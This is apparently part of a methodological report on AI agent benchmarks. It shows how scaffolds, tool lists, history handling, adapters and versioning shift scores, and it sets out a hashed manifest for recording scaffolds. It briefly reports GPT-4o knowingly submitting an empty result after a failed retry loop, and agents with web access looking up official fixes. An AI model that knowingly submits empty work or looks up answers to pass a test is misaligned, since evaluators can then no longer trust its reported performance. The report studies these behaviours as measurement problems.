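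The effect on token use varied widely. In 13 cases, the same model completed the task in the same scaffold with both interfaces. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so most of these ratios could be due to chance. The largest ratio, which was not due to chance, came from a model with 27 billion parameters in Codex. It used about 83,000 tokens with the command line and 2.4 million with MCP. Both runs succeeded, but the MCP run would have failed under a limit of one million tokens.

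Two evaluators who both report "GitHub MCP server" may have shown their models very different text. Four of the scaffolds sent all 44 tool definitions with every request. The fifth, Hermes, sent seven, including one tool for looking up the others and one for calling them. Its median MCP run used 71,000 tokens, compared with 217,000 for the other four. Hermes also differs from them in other ways, so how it sends tool definitions may not explain the whole gap.

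Offering a tool also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In a companion experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached the MCP tools in 21 runs. Only six runs used them exclusively, and another six completed the task in the shell without calling them. Naming the intended interface in the prompt changed little, but removing the shell's GitHub credentials worked, and most of the recorded MCP runs then used the MCP tools alone. The record should therefore include the credentials and permissions as well as the prompt, and a log of the tools the agent called.

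Without such a log, a setup error can look like an ordinary partial failure, as one did in the same study. One scaffold's settings file gave the MCP server's credential as a variable name, which the scaffold failed to replace with its value, so GitHub refused every call. The model still received the tool definitions, and the agent still called the tools. The problem was mentioned only in the agent's closing message. After the team corrected the setting, the agent completed all three repeats.

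The record should also include the replies that tools return. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, agents had to download records from a simulated trade-statistics service whose pages are numbered from 1. GPT-4o always requested page 0 first, and the service returned an error marked as retryable. In 14 of 30 attempts, the model eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up, then knowingly submitted an empty result. The misleading retry flag is a plausible cause of these failures, but nobody tested a clearer message, so the effect on the score is unknown. Hao and colleagues leave this kind of detail out of their list.

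### A tool list that only grows

Ke and colleagues tested whether adding tools can hurt an agent's performance even when all its earlier tools remain available and unchanged. They released each benchmark's tools in stages, from those needed by the most tasks to those needed by the fewest. Each task entered the test at the first stage that offered all the tools it needed, and agents attempted it again at every later stage. By the last stage, an average of 89 percent of the available tools were irrelevant to the task being attempted.

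GPT-5 in a simple ReAct loop passed 26.0 percent of EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks when it saw only the tools each task required, and 30.2 percent when it saw the full list. Token use nearly tripled, from 27 million to 76 million. Ke and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from extra tools but have to search more to use them. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate rose only slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 percent, while the average score with partial credit fell from 34.6 to 30.0.

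The average over all tasks can rise while older tasks get worse. To measure this, let P_{t,i} be the pass rate at stage t on the tasks that entered at stage i, and let n_i be the number of those tasks. With T stages in total, the change on older tasks is

[n_1(P_{T,1} − P_{1,1}) + … + n_{T−1}(P_{T,T−1} − P_{T−1,T−1})] / (n_1 + … + n_{T−1}).

A negative value means that agents fail tasks they used to solve, even though the model and the necessary tools are the same. Ke and colleagues express the change relative to the earlier pass rate. In their summary, the worst loss was 5.3 percent for growing tool lists, 4.0 percent for growing libraries of procedures, and 34.7 percent for a growing pool of specialist agents to which a lead agent delegates the work. An overview figure in the same paper gives larger losses of 12.1, 13.8 and 46.4 percent, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

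The 34.7 percent loss could also come from a handful of tasks, since it occurred on Agents' Last Exam, where the lead agent passed only about 4 percent of tasks with the full pool. The delegation logs from EnterpriseOps-Gym are better evidence that a larger pool disrupts delegation that previously worked. On tasks that agents no longer solved, they had often stopped calling a specialist that had contributed to the earlier success, and distraction by the new additions to the pool was not the main problem.

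The library of procedures probably did less damage because a model sees a procedure only if it looks it up, and models differ in how often they do. When the library held only what each task needed, Codex with GPT-5.5 used 82 percent of the procedures and Claude Code used 15 percent, while agents based on GPT-5 used almost none. A component that has no effect with one model can therefore matter with its successor, so an evaluator who stops recording it may be omitting something important.

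### History and memory

Lewis compared two ways of handling a long history in a coding scaffold called Yuj. In the control condition, the model received the whole history at every call, and the run ended when the history no longer fit in the context window. In the treatment condition, the scaffold shortened old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and cut the rest to their beginning and end, with lower length limits for older results.

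The treatment also included a detector for repeated or stalled work, which told the model to try a different approach, and safeguards against a few common command errors. The experiment measured the combined effect of all the changes, and nobody has tested them separately. It used Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, with one attempt per task in each condition.

| Benchmark | Context window (tokens) | Tasks | Solved, control | Solved, treatment |
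|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |

The gain disappears in the largest window, where fewer than 1 percent of runs reached the limit. In the smallest window, many control runs filled the window before the agent had finished reading the code. The treatment let the agent continue, and it took about twice as many steps in total. Without retuning, the same package also raised the number of tasks solved by three other models in the smallest window, from 22 to 53, 16 to 25 and 32 to 54.

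The control is a fair example of a simple scaffold. With GPT-5.5, its results matched mini-SWE-agent's on 87.6 percent of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. But products such as Codex condense their history when it grows too long, so they would probably gain less from the treatment than a scaffold that stops at that point.

The most important detail for versioning is that both conditions ran the same scaffold code and differed only in a package of settings. A record of only the scaffold's name and release number would have been identical for the condition that solved 43 tasks and the one that solved 72. It would also have omitted the size of the context window, which determined whether the settings made any difference.

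Another of Lewis's results shows how a version mismatch can make a comparison harder to interpret. On FeatureBench, a test of adding features to existing software, the treatment raised the average share of target tests passed from 23.9 to 30.7 percent even in the largest window, although each condition fully solved only five tasks. This comparison pairs an earlier version of the treatment with a later, corrected version of the control, so part of the difference could come from the correction.

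Some scaffolds also carry notes from one task to the next. Ke and colleagues tested several such memory systems with the growing tool lists. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the best of them raised the pass rate from 30.2 to 38.6 percent. A system that stored past attempts unedited reached 33.0 percent there, but on Agents' Last Exam it lowered the pass rate from 12.2 to 7.9 percent. Adding tool definitions to the notes of another system cut its pass rate from 36.9 to 30.3 percent. The score of an agent with a memory depends on what the memory contained at the start and on the practice tasks that filled it, and neither is visible in the scaffold's code.

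### The control loop and worked examples

The control loop determines how the model states its next action and what happens after an error. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has four scaffold options. One uses structured tool calls, and another, few-shot, adds worked examples to the prompt. In the other two, ReAct and act, the model writes its actions as text, but only ReAct includes a written reasoning step. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives the average score for three models on the same 15 retail tasks, with one attempt at each.

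| Scaffold option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The largest change was in GPT-4o's score, which fell by 0.267 in ReAct. Chance alone produced a change half that size when a rerun of Sonnet with tool calls scored 0.867 instead of 0.733. None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst option. The worked examples did not change Sonnet's score, and they lowered Haiku's by two tasks, which is no larger than the change from the Sonnet rerun. Worked examples can also inflate a score, as in τ-bench's airline tasks, where the examples overlap with the test.

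These options differ in more than their reasoning format. The tool-call scaffold keeps only the first of several simultaneous calls, and it ends the attempt if the model produces a malformed one. The ReAct scaffold lets the attempt continue after a malformed call. A description such as "ReAct versus tool calling" omits both rules, though either could decide whether a task passes.

The effect of planning, another part of the loop, also depends on the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study that tested one scaffold on four open-weight models, removing components to see their effect. Planning made the weaker models more accurate, but mainly reduced cost for the stronger ones.

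The clearest evidence on the loop comes from the simulated trade-statistics service. In the benchmark's original scaffold, the software retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicate records and submits the result. In a slimmed-down version, the model has to do all of this. Seven models each made five attempts in each scaffold at one task with duplicated records. The score was F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted. In the original scaffold, all seven models scored 1.000, with identical submissions. In the slimmed-down version, four models still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

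Whether this change of scaffold matters depends on whether the model can do the work itself. For the four strongest models it made no difference on this task, though GPT-5 scored zero in one of ten attempts on a harder task with several kinds of fault. The paper derives a simple condition from such results. Let D_claimed be the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to test, and D_model the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. The score can support a claim about the model's ability only if

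D_claimed ⊆ D_model.

A version record should state which decisions the scaffold makes instead of the model. If an update adds automatic retries, the model no longer decides whether to retry, and the new score may no longer measure the same ability.

Handing more work to the model can also limit its score regardless of its skill. One task requires the agent to submit 750 records in a single reply, which takes roughly 40,500 tokens at about 54 tokens per record. With a reply limit of 6,000 tokens, the agent can submit at most about 15 percent of them. Even if every submitted record is correct, F1 cannot exceed 2 × 0.15 / (1 + 0.15), or about 0.26. A reader who didn't know the reply limit would attribute the low score to the model.

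### The benchmark adapter

The adapter between a scaffold and a benchmark can matter more than anything inside the scaffold. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on 350 coding tasks with the model GLM 5.1. With a minimal adapter, the agent had to write out its changes as a patch, a text format with exact line numbers and context. With the full adapter, it edited the files directly and the evaluation runner generated the patch. The pass rate, averaged over three runs each, was 19.3 percent with the minimal adapter and 71.2 percent with the full one. Liu and Han quote slightly different figures for the same comparison.

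Most of the gap comes from formatting. With the minimal adapter, 69.1 percent of the patches could not be applied to the repository, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5 percent failed this way. Among the patches that did apply, about 62 percent solved the task with the minimal adapter and about 72 percent with the full one. If the unusable patches would otherwise have solved the task as often as the others, formatting errors account for roughly 43 points of the 52-point gap.

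The code that prepares the repository can also change the score. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their task containers still held the project's later history, including the official bug fix. They removed that history and tested eight models again in OpenClaw. None scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points. These were single runs, so part of each change may be due to chance. The cleanup did not change the agent's own code, so a record of the scaffold alone would not have shown the cleanup.

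### The components compared

The table gives one measured effect for each component, from experiments that kept the model and the tasks the same. Some, particularly those on history and the control loop, changed more than one detail at once.

| Component | How it affects the model | Measured effect | When it shrinks or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Steer every step, including which resources the model uses | 18.9 to 24.1 percent after GEPA rewrote the instructions (Ke and colleagues) | On Agents' Last Exam, the same method brought no gain |
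| Tool interface | Determines the available actions and the length of each request | No overall effect on completion; up to 29 times the tokens (Alier Forment and colleagues) | Most cost differences were within the variation between reruns |
| Size of the tool list | Adds options, but also irrelevant text | 26.0 to 30.2 percent with the full list; losses on some older tasks (Ke and colleagues) | Little change in pass rate on Agents' Last Exam |
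| History | Determines what the model can still see, and whether the run can continue | 43 to 72 of 169 tasks (Lewis) | With a window of 262,144 tokens |
| Memory across tasks | Supplies notes from earlier attempts | 30.2 to 38.6 percent (Ke and colleagues) | No gain on Agents' Last Exam |
| Worked examples | Show the model what to imitate | Two of 15 tasks lost by Haiku (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*) | No change for Sonnet; no larger than the variation in a rerun |
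| Control loop | Divides the work between software and model | F1 of 1.000 to zero for two weaker models (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*) | With models that can do the work themselves |
| Adapter | Turns the agent's work into something the grader accepts | 19.3 to 71.2 percent (Zheng and colleagues) | Mostly gone among patches that could be applied |

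## How a scaffold change can pass for a model change

Any scaffold component can change between the tests of an old model and its successor. The two scores then differ for more than one reason, but a reader who sees only the models' names will attribute the whole difference to the model. An improved scaffold can exaggerate a new model's improvement, and one poorly matched to the new model can make it look worse than its predecessor.

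### Two scores, three unknowns

Suppose an evaluator tested an old model M₁ in scaffold S₁ and a new model M₂ in scaffold S₂. Each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the scaffold and an effect of the particular pair:

B(M, S) = average + a(M) + b(S) + c(M, S).

The difference between the two scores is then

B(M₂, S₂) − B(M₁, S₁) = [a(M₂) − a(M₁)] + [b(S₂) − b(S₁)] + [c(M₂, S₂) − c(M₁, S₁)].

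The evaluator knows the left side of the equation, but the right side has three unknowns, and infinitely many combinations of values fit. In statistical terms, the model's effect is not identified. Adding tasks or reruns makes both scores more precise, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between them is due to the model.

Zhang and colleagues' grid includes the scores that are normally missing. In the table, Kimi K2.6 stands in for the old model and GPT-5.4 for the new one, although they come from different companies.

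| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 ("old") | 52.0 | 59.0 | +7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 ("new") | 55.0 | 58.5 | +3.5 |
| Gain from the model | +3.0 | −0.5 | |

An evaluator who tested only the old model (Kimi) in the minimal scaffold and the new model (GPT-5.4) in the improved one would report a rise from 52.0 to 58.5, which could be mistaken for a 6.5-point gain from the new model alone. The new model scores 3.0 points higher than the old one in the minimal scaffold and 0.5 points lower in the improved one, so its measured contribution depends on which change is counted first. If the model changes first, it adds 3.0 points and the scaffold adds 3.5. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 7.0 points and the model subtracts 0.5. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the improved scaffold raises Kimi's score by 7.0 points but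 GPT-5.4's by only 3.5.

Pairing Kimi with the improved scaffold and GPT-5.4 with the minimal one would have reversed the result, making GPT-5.4 appear 4.0 points worse than Kimi.

Chance also affects these scores. If a share f of n tasks flips between pass and fail on a rerun, the average of two runs has a standard error of √(f/4n). On Liu and Han's hard tasks, f was about 13 percent. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points for each score in the table, 2.5 points for the difference between two scores, and 3.6 points for the interaction, which combines all four scores. The 6.5-point rise and Kimi's 7.0-point gain from the scaffold are therefore probably real. The model's effects of +3.0 and −0.5 points could both be due to chance, and so could the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues' paired runs agreed more closely than this flip rate predicts, so the true errors may be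 smaller.

This calculation covers only reruns of the same 100 tasks. Scores would also vary with the choice of tasks, and including that variation raises the standard error of each score to almost 5 points. The example shows how attribution can go wrong, but it is too small to show which model is better at programming.

Zhang and colleagues call a grid of two models and two scaffolds the minimal valid design. The task order, environment, grading script, API parameters and stopping rules have to stay the same. Even one extra run of the old model in the new scaffold, called a bridging run, would show the effect of changing the model in that scaffold.

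Without such a run, a statistical model can estimate the missing score, but not precisely enough. Bulut withheld submissions to SWE-bench Verified and predicted their scores from the rest. For 36 of them, the remaining data included both the model and the scaffold, but never together. Predictions for those 36 were off by 7.4 points on average, more than the whole rise in the example. Averaging the same model's other scores worked about as well. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds overlap more, the average error was 4.1 points.

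### Why models and scaffolds change together

Developers often adapt a scaffold to a new model before the model's release. Anthropic, for example, began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model came out. The new model's first users therefore also get a new scaffold.

Companies also publish scores from their own scaffolds. According to reports that Zhang and colleagues collected, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72 to 75 percent in xAI's scaffold. A reader who compared xAI's figure with another model's score in SWE-agent would credit Grok 4 with about 15 points that came from the scaffold.

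Sometimes a new model won't run in the old scaffold. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compares how well three Claude models follow the instructions in a project's files. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ran in version 2.1.92 of Claude Code, but Opus 4.7 needed version 2.1.123 because the older version could not send requests in the format that the new model's adaptive thinking requires. The study discloses this difference wherever it compares models. Only a test of the older models in the new version could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold.

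### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Scaffolds change much faster than models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 10 releases a week for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, and 18 for OpenCode, including preview builds. Many such agents update themselves or press users to update. Citing complaints from forums and issue trackers, the paper reports that users usually blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update.

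To isolate the scaffold's effect, they tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one unchanging model, a self-hosted Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt.

The share of tasks solved ranged from 23 to 39 percent across releases, averaging 30.5 percent, with no significant trend over time. Some of the best results came from early releases. Token use, however, rose by over 70 percent, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The opening prompt had grown by about 8 percent, and the agent took 18 percent more turns, sending the growing history again on each one.

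Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that chance cannot explain the changes in the solve rate, because the two runs agreed on 87.7 percent of tasks and a statistical test found no difference between them. But the test only checks whether one run was systematically better than the other, so two equally noisy runs would pass it. The agreement rate implies considerable noise. If 12.3 percent of tasks flip, the formula above gives each release's score a standard error of 2.5 points, and the difference between two releases a standard error of 3.5 points.

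Chance alone would therefore spread the scores of 35 identical releases over about 10 points. The observed spread was 16 points, which would be rare if all the releases were equally good. Some were probably better than others, but the data can't reliably show which. The largest gain between consecutive releases was 7 points, from 27 percent in v0.5.0 to 34 percent in v0.5.1, and chance would typically produce a largest gain of about that size across 34 such comparisons. The noise also weakens the finding that the agent did not improve, because a gradual gain of around 4 points over the whole series would be hard to detect.

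The paper's figures for individual releases are sometimes inconsistent. It gives v0.5.0 a solve rate of 27 percent in one place and 32.5 percent in another. With 100 attempts per release, the rate should be a whole number, so 27 is more plausible. The token increase in v0.1.5 is 52 percent in one passage and 139 percent in another. The long-term rise in token use is more reliable than the change reported for any single release.

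Still, v0.5.1 contained a five-line change to the default sampling settings that could have had a large effect. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination and sampling setting. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended setting and 20.4 percent with randomness set to zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. A new default could therefore look like a much better model to users running one model and make little difference to users running another.

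None of the updates that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined failed Qwen Code's automated checks. The project has more than 300 unit tests as well as integration and end-to-end tests, but they don't measure how many tasks the agent solves or how many tokens it uses. In v0.1.5, rewritten search tools and a new format for tool output coincided with the sharp rise in token use, while the solve rate stayed at 26 percent.

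Adding a benchmark to those checks would be expensive. In the power analysis that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite, detecting a 2-point change takes nine runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change's size, so if that figure holds, detecting a 3-point drop would take about four runs of SWE-bench Verified, or 2,000 attempts. A project with ten releases a week is unlikely to do that for each one.

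A year of scaffold updates may not change a score detectably. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from September 2025, a year older than the one in their main experiment. The model solved 34 of their 45 hard tasks, within one task of its results in the newer version, but produced a quarter as much output because the old version did not turn on extended thinking by default. A test this small could miss a difference of several points, but it does not suggest that old scaffolds generally lower new models' scores.

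### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. The model had not changed, and developers who called it directly through the API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
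| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic told users about the new default in Claude Code, but most kept it.

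The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn as well. The model continued to act without access to its reasons for earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. An ordinary benchmark probably wouldn't reveal this, because agents in a test don't usually pause for an hour.

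Anthropic found the problems hard to reproduce. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a vague, general decline, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use showed the problems at first. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds, and an internal server experiment further complicated the search. The bug had already passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause.

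Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build. An outside tester could have narrowed down the cause by running the same model through the API in a fixed scaffold. Stable scores would have suggested that the problem was in the product rather than the model.

The third change added one instruction to the system prompt, which limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

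Anthropic does not report the size of that evaluation or the number of runs. A company that looks at many evaluations may see a drop this large in one of them by chance, although the same result for two models makes chance less likely. Liu and colleagues found that the top eight entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were within 14 tasks (2.8 points) of one another, so a 3-point loss could move an entry from first place to eighth.

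The prompt change also reached users on the same day as Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 in Claude Code one week with Opus 4.7 the next had changed both the model and the scaffold. If the instruction lowered scores, the comparison understated the new model's advantage. The default reasoning effort differs as well, since Claude Code now sets it higher for Opus 4.7 than for other models.

Published research may have the same problem. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of successive software upgrades, compares eight models, three of them from Anthropic. The experiments ran from April 17 to May 5, with Claude Code versions 2.1.113 to 2.1.126. Anthropic removed the prompt instruction in version 2.1.116, so some of the Claude sessions may have included it and others may not have. The paper sets reasoning effort explicitly, which rules out the changed default as a cause. But it gives the versions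 only as a range. If the models ran on different days, the prompt could account for part of the difference in their results.

### When a scaffold makes a new model look worse

A scaffold that suits one model may not suit its successor. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, in three scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One scaffold was their own, AgentSPEX, in which developers write an agent's workflow as a structured text file.

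| Scaffold | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0 | 71.2 | −6.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8 | 75.6 | −1.2 |
| AgentSPEX | 77.2 | 77.0 | −0.2 |

An evaluator who used only Live-SWE-agent would conclude that the new model was considerably worse. In the other two scaffolds, the models scored about the same. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the scores of identical runs had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of at most 2.5 points. Only the drop in Live-SWE-agent is clearly larger than that.

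Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from tight coupling. When a scaffold's prompts and control flow are mixed together in its code, a small change in the model's behavior may require changes to both. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison favors their own system. An error in connecting Opus 4.6 to Live-SWE-agent could produce the same result. The score for Opus 4.5 in that scaffold also comes partly from the scaffold's developers, so the two tests may have differed in other ways.

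A larger and better-measured example comes from Bjarnason and colleagues' reruns, which used two scaffolds. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained that model in the first, R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote the second, a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, so none of the models had trained in it. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over ten runs at each model's recommended sampling setting.

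| Model | R2E-Gym | nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (32 billion parameters) | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| Devstral-2 (123 billion parameters) | 34.9 | 63.5 |

Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview score about the same in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent. With ten runs of 500 tasks each, the standard errors are about half a point or less, so chance can't explain the contrast. The scores don't show why Devstral-2 does worse in R2E-Gym, although an unfamiliar action format is a plausible cause. A team that used R2E-Gym to decide whether to replace DeepSWE-preview with Devstral-2 would have missed a gain of 32 points.

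Similarly, Bulut notes that on the SWE-bench leaderboard, an agent from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53 percent, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst. GPT-4o solved 26 percent of tasks with that agent, compared with 38 to 39 percent in two other scaffolds.

A new model can also behave in ways that a scaffold doesn't accommodate. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* ran Claude Code in a mode where the user can't reply, and in some sessions Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question and wrote no code. The study reports these sessions separately and measures how well Opus 4.7 followed instructions only in sessions where it produced code. A benchmark that checks only for a working fix would count each session that ended in a question as a failure, though in ordinary use someone could have answered.

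## When two scaffolds count as the same: names, releases and hashes

To compare two models in the same scaffold, an evaluator has to know that both used the same one. The loosest identifier is the product name, followed by the release number. Stricter ones are the source commit (a saved state of the program's code), a content hash of the files, and a hash of the text the model received. Each reveals differences that looser identifiers miss, but even the strictest fails in some cases.

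### Names, releases and commits

The same product name can refer to two different scaffolds in one results table. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agent products, ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Codex 0.111.0 but GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 in Codex 0.80.0 because of API compatibility. It reports both versions. Had it reported only "Codex", the GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 runs would have seemed to differ only in the model.

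The name "Codex CLI" can refer to different scaffolds from one run to the next, because the program updates itself. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), a study of agents that follow navigation instructions, therefore records the version with every run. For later runs, the team kept the program file fixed and recorded its hash.

A release number would distinguish these versions, and consecutive releases can differ greatly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Each release ran in a fresh container with the same one-line prompt, and a local server stood in for the model provider. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others, which shrank the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Release 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day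 later. *AlphaEval* used 2.1.70. If it had used 2.1.69, the models would probably have started with about a quarter of the text.

Paixão and colleagues compared the first request from each release with that from the next, after masking dates and similar details. Only 29 percent of updates changed the instructions or tool definitions in that request. The other 71 percent may still have changed the program's code.

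A scaffold's release number doesn't specify its settings. In March 2026, *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, changed the options for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI to block internet access, while their release numbers stayed at 2.1.47 and 1.0.2. Readers need to know about this change because agents with web access sometimes look up the official fix. *Embodied Agents Take Control* replaced the entire system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK with the task briefing but gave Codex the briefing as a user message, and readers can't learn either choice from the release numbers.

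For open-source scaffolds, the commit identifies the code exactly, as long as the evaluator ran that code unmodified. In *Mingbird* (2026), which compares several scaffolds for small models on one computer, the program that ran the tests differed from the one in the project's source code, so the team published the difference as a patch. Without the patch, a reader who downloaded the source would have rerun the tests with a different program.

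Prompts that depend on the model cause another problem. Paixão and colleagues point out that editing one line of code can switch a model to another prompt file. The model then gets new instructions although neither file has changed, so a record that tracks only prompt files would miss the change. Two models can also get different instructions from the same commit, so a difference between their scores may come partly from the instructions. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Claw-Eval* by giving their scaffold no prompt, branch or retry rule that applies only to certain models.

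### Hashing the files and the requests

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one byte produces an unrelated string, and in practice two different files never share one. If the evaluator hashes the settings along with the code, the result reflects local edits and changed options, whatever the version label. However, some of what shapes a run comes from outside the scaffold's files:

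- A feature flag, which is a switch in the program, can determine whether the scaffold sends a piece of text at all. If the company controls the flag from a server, the text can change overnight while every file stays the same.
- Outside services supply some of the tool definitions. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) warns that such services may change their descriptions and formats without notice. An agent connected to one would then read new text although nobody had touched the scaffold.
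- Other software can alter requests on their way to the model. In the *Mingbird* tests, Goose and OpenCode sent their requests through a local proxy, which rewrote the temperature (a randomness setting) and the thinking option every time.
- Scaffolds can call models other than the one under test. OpenCode and some releases of Claude Code ask a model to write a session title, and all five products that Paixão and colleagues studied can now delegate work to subagents. If the settings give only a general label for a helper model, the provider can put a different model behind that label.

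Hashing the requests catches changed flags, fetched tool definitions and rewritten settings, provided the evaluator captures each request after the last program that can alter it. Requests to helper models need to be captured and hashed the same way. With a hosted model, the evaluator can usually hash only the text as sent, which may differ from what the model reads because the provider's server can rearrange it or add to it, as OpenAI's does for Codex.

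This identifier is also too strict. Many agents insert the current date, so an unchanged scaffold would get a new hash every day. Before comparing requests, Paixão and colleagues replaced five kinds of value with placeholders: the date, the temporary folder, the installation folder, the kernel version, and Claude Code's release number. Evaluators can do the same before hashing, as long as they keep the original text in case one of these values turns out to matter.

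Two scaffolds can also send identical first requests and then differ in what they cut, when they retry and when they stop. Lewis's scaffold, for example, began to shorten old tool results only partway through a run. Comparing later requests doesn't solve this, because they contain the model's replies, which vary from run to run.

An evaluator needs to compare both the source files and the text sent to the model. If the files match but the text differs, the cause is probably a flag, an external tool server, a proxy or a prompt that depends on the model. If the text matches but the files differ, the change may affect later steps, or it may be trivial, such as a new code comment. If both match, the scaffolds are the same for practical purposes, apart from anything that happens on the provider's servers.

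Evaluation reports need to keep the text as well as its hash, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The text takes up almost no space. Among the five agents' latest first requests, the longest is Qwen Code's, at about 125,000 characters, roughly the length of a short book.

### Building the manifest

A manifest lists each part of the scaffold with its hash. Separate hashes are more useful than a single hash of the whole folder, which would show only that something had changed. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), which describes a system for agents with lasting personas, calculates separate hashes for materials, prompts, schemas and settings.

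1. **Collect everything the run used.** Fill in default values, user settings and environment variables, and follow references to other files. In AgentSPEX, the workflow language of Wang, Huang and colleagues, a sample research agent has a main file that calls a second file for searching and summarizing. Hashing only the main file would miss any change to the second.
2. **Divide it into entries.** Use one each for the system prompt, the templates, the tool definitions, the tool code, the loop and context settings, the adapter, and the dependencies (the outside software that the scaffold relies on). Templates include the task message, error messages and the request to summarize old history.
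3. **Put each entry in a standard form.** Settings files should have their fields in a fixed order and their numbers in a fixed format, so that two files with the same meaning get the same hash.
4. **Hash each entry, then hash the list of names and hashes.**
5. **Save the requests.** Keep the files and the requests together with the manifest.

*AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry for AI agents that checks an agent's manifest, converts it to a standard form and stores it under its hash. The registry then attaches test results to that hash and to a particular version of the agent. The manifest's required fields cover declared capabilities, permissions and dependencies, among other things, but not the text of the prompts. Two agents with different prompts could therefore have the same hash if everything they declare is the same.

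In the third step, prompts should keep their exact spacing and line breaks, and tools should stay in their original order, because models can be sensitive to these details. The manifest should record which credentials the agent had, but not the passwords or access keys themselves.

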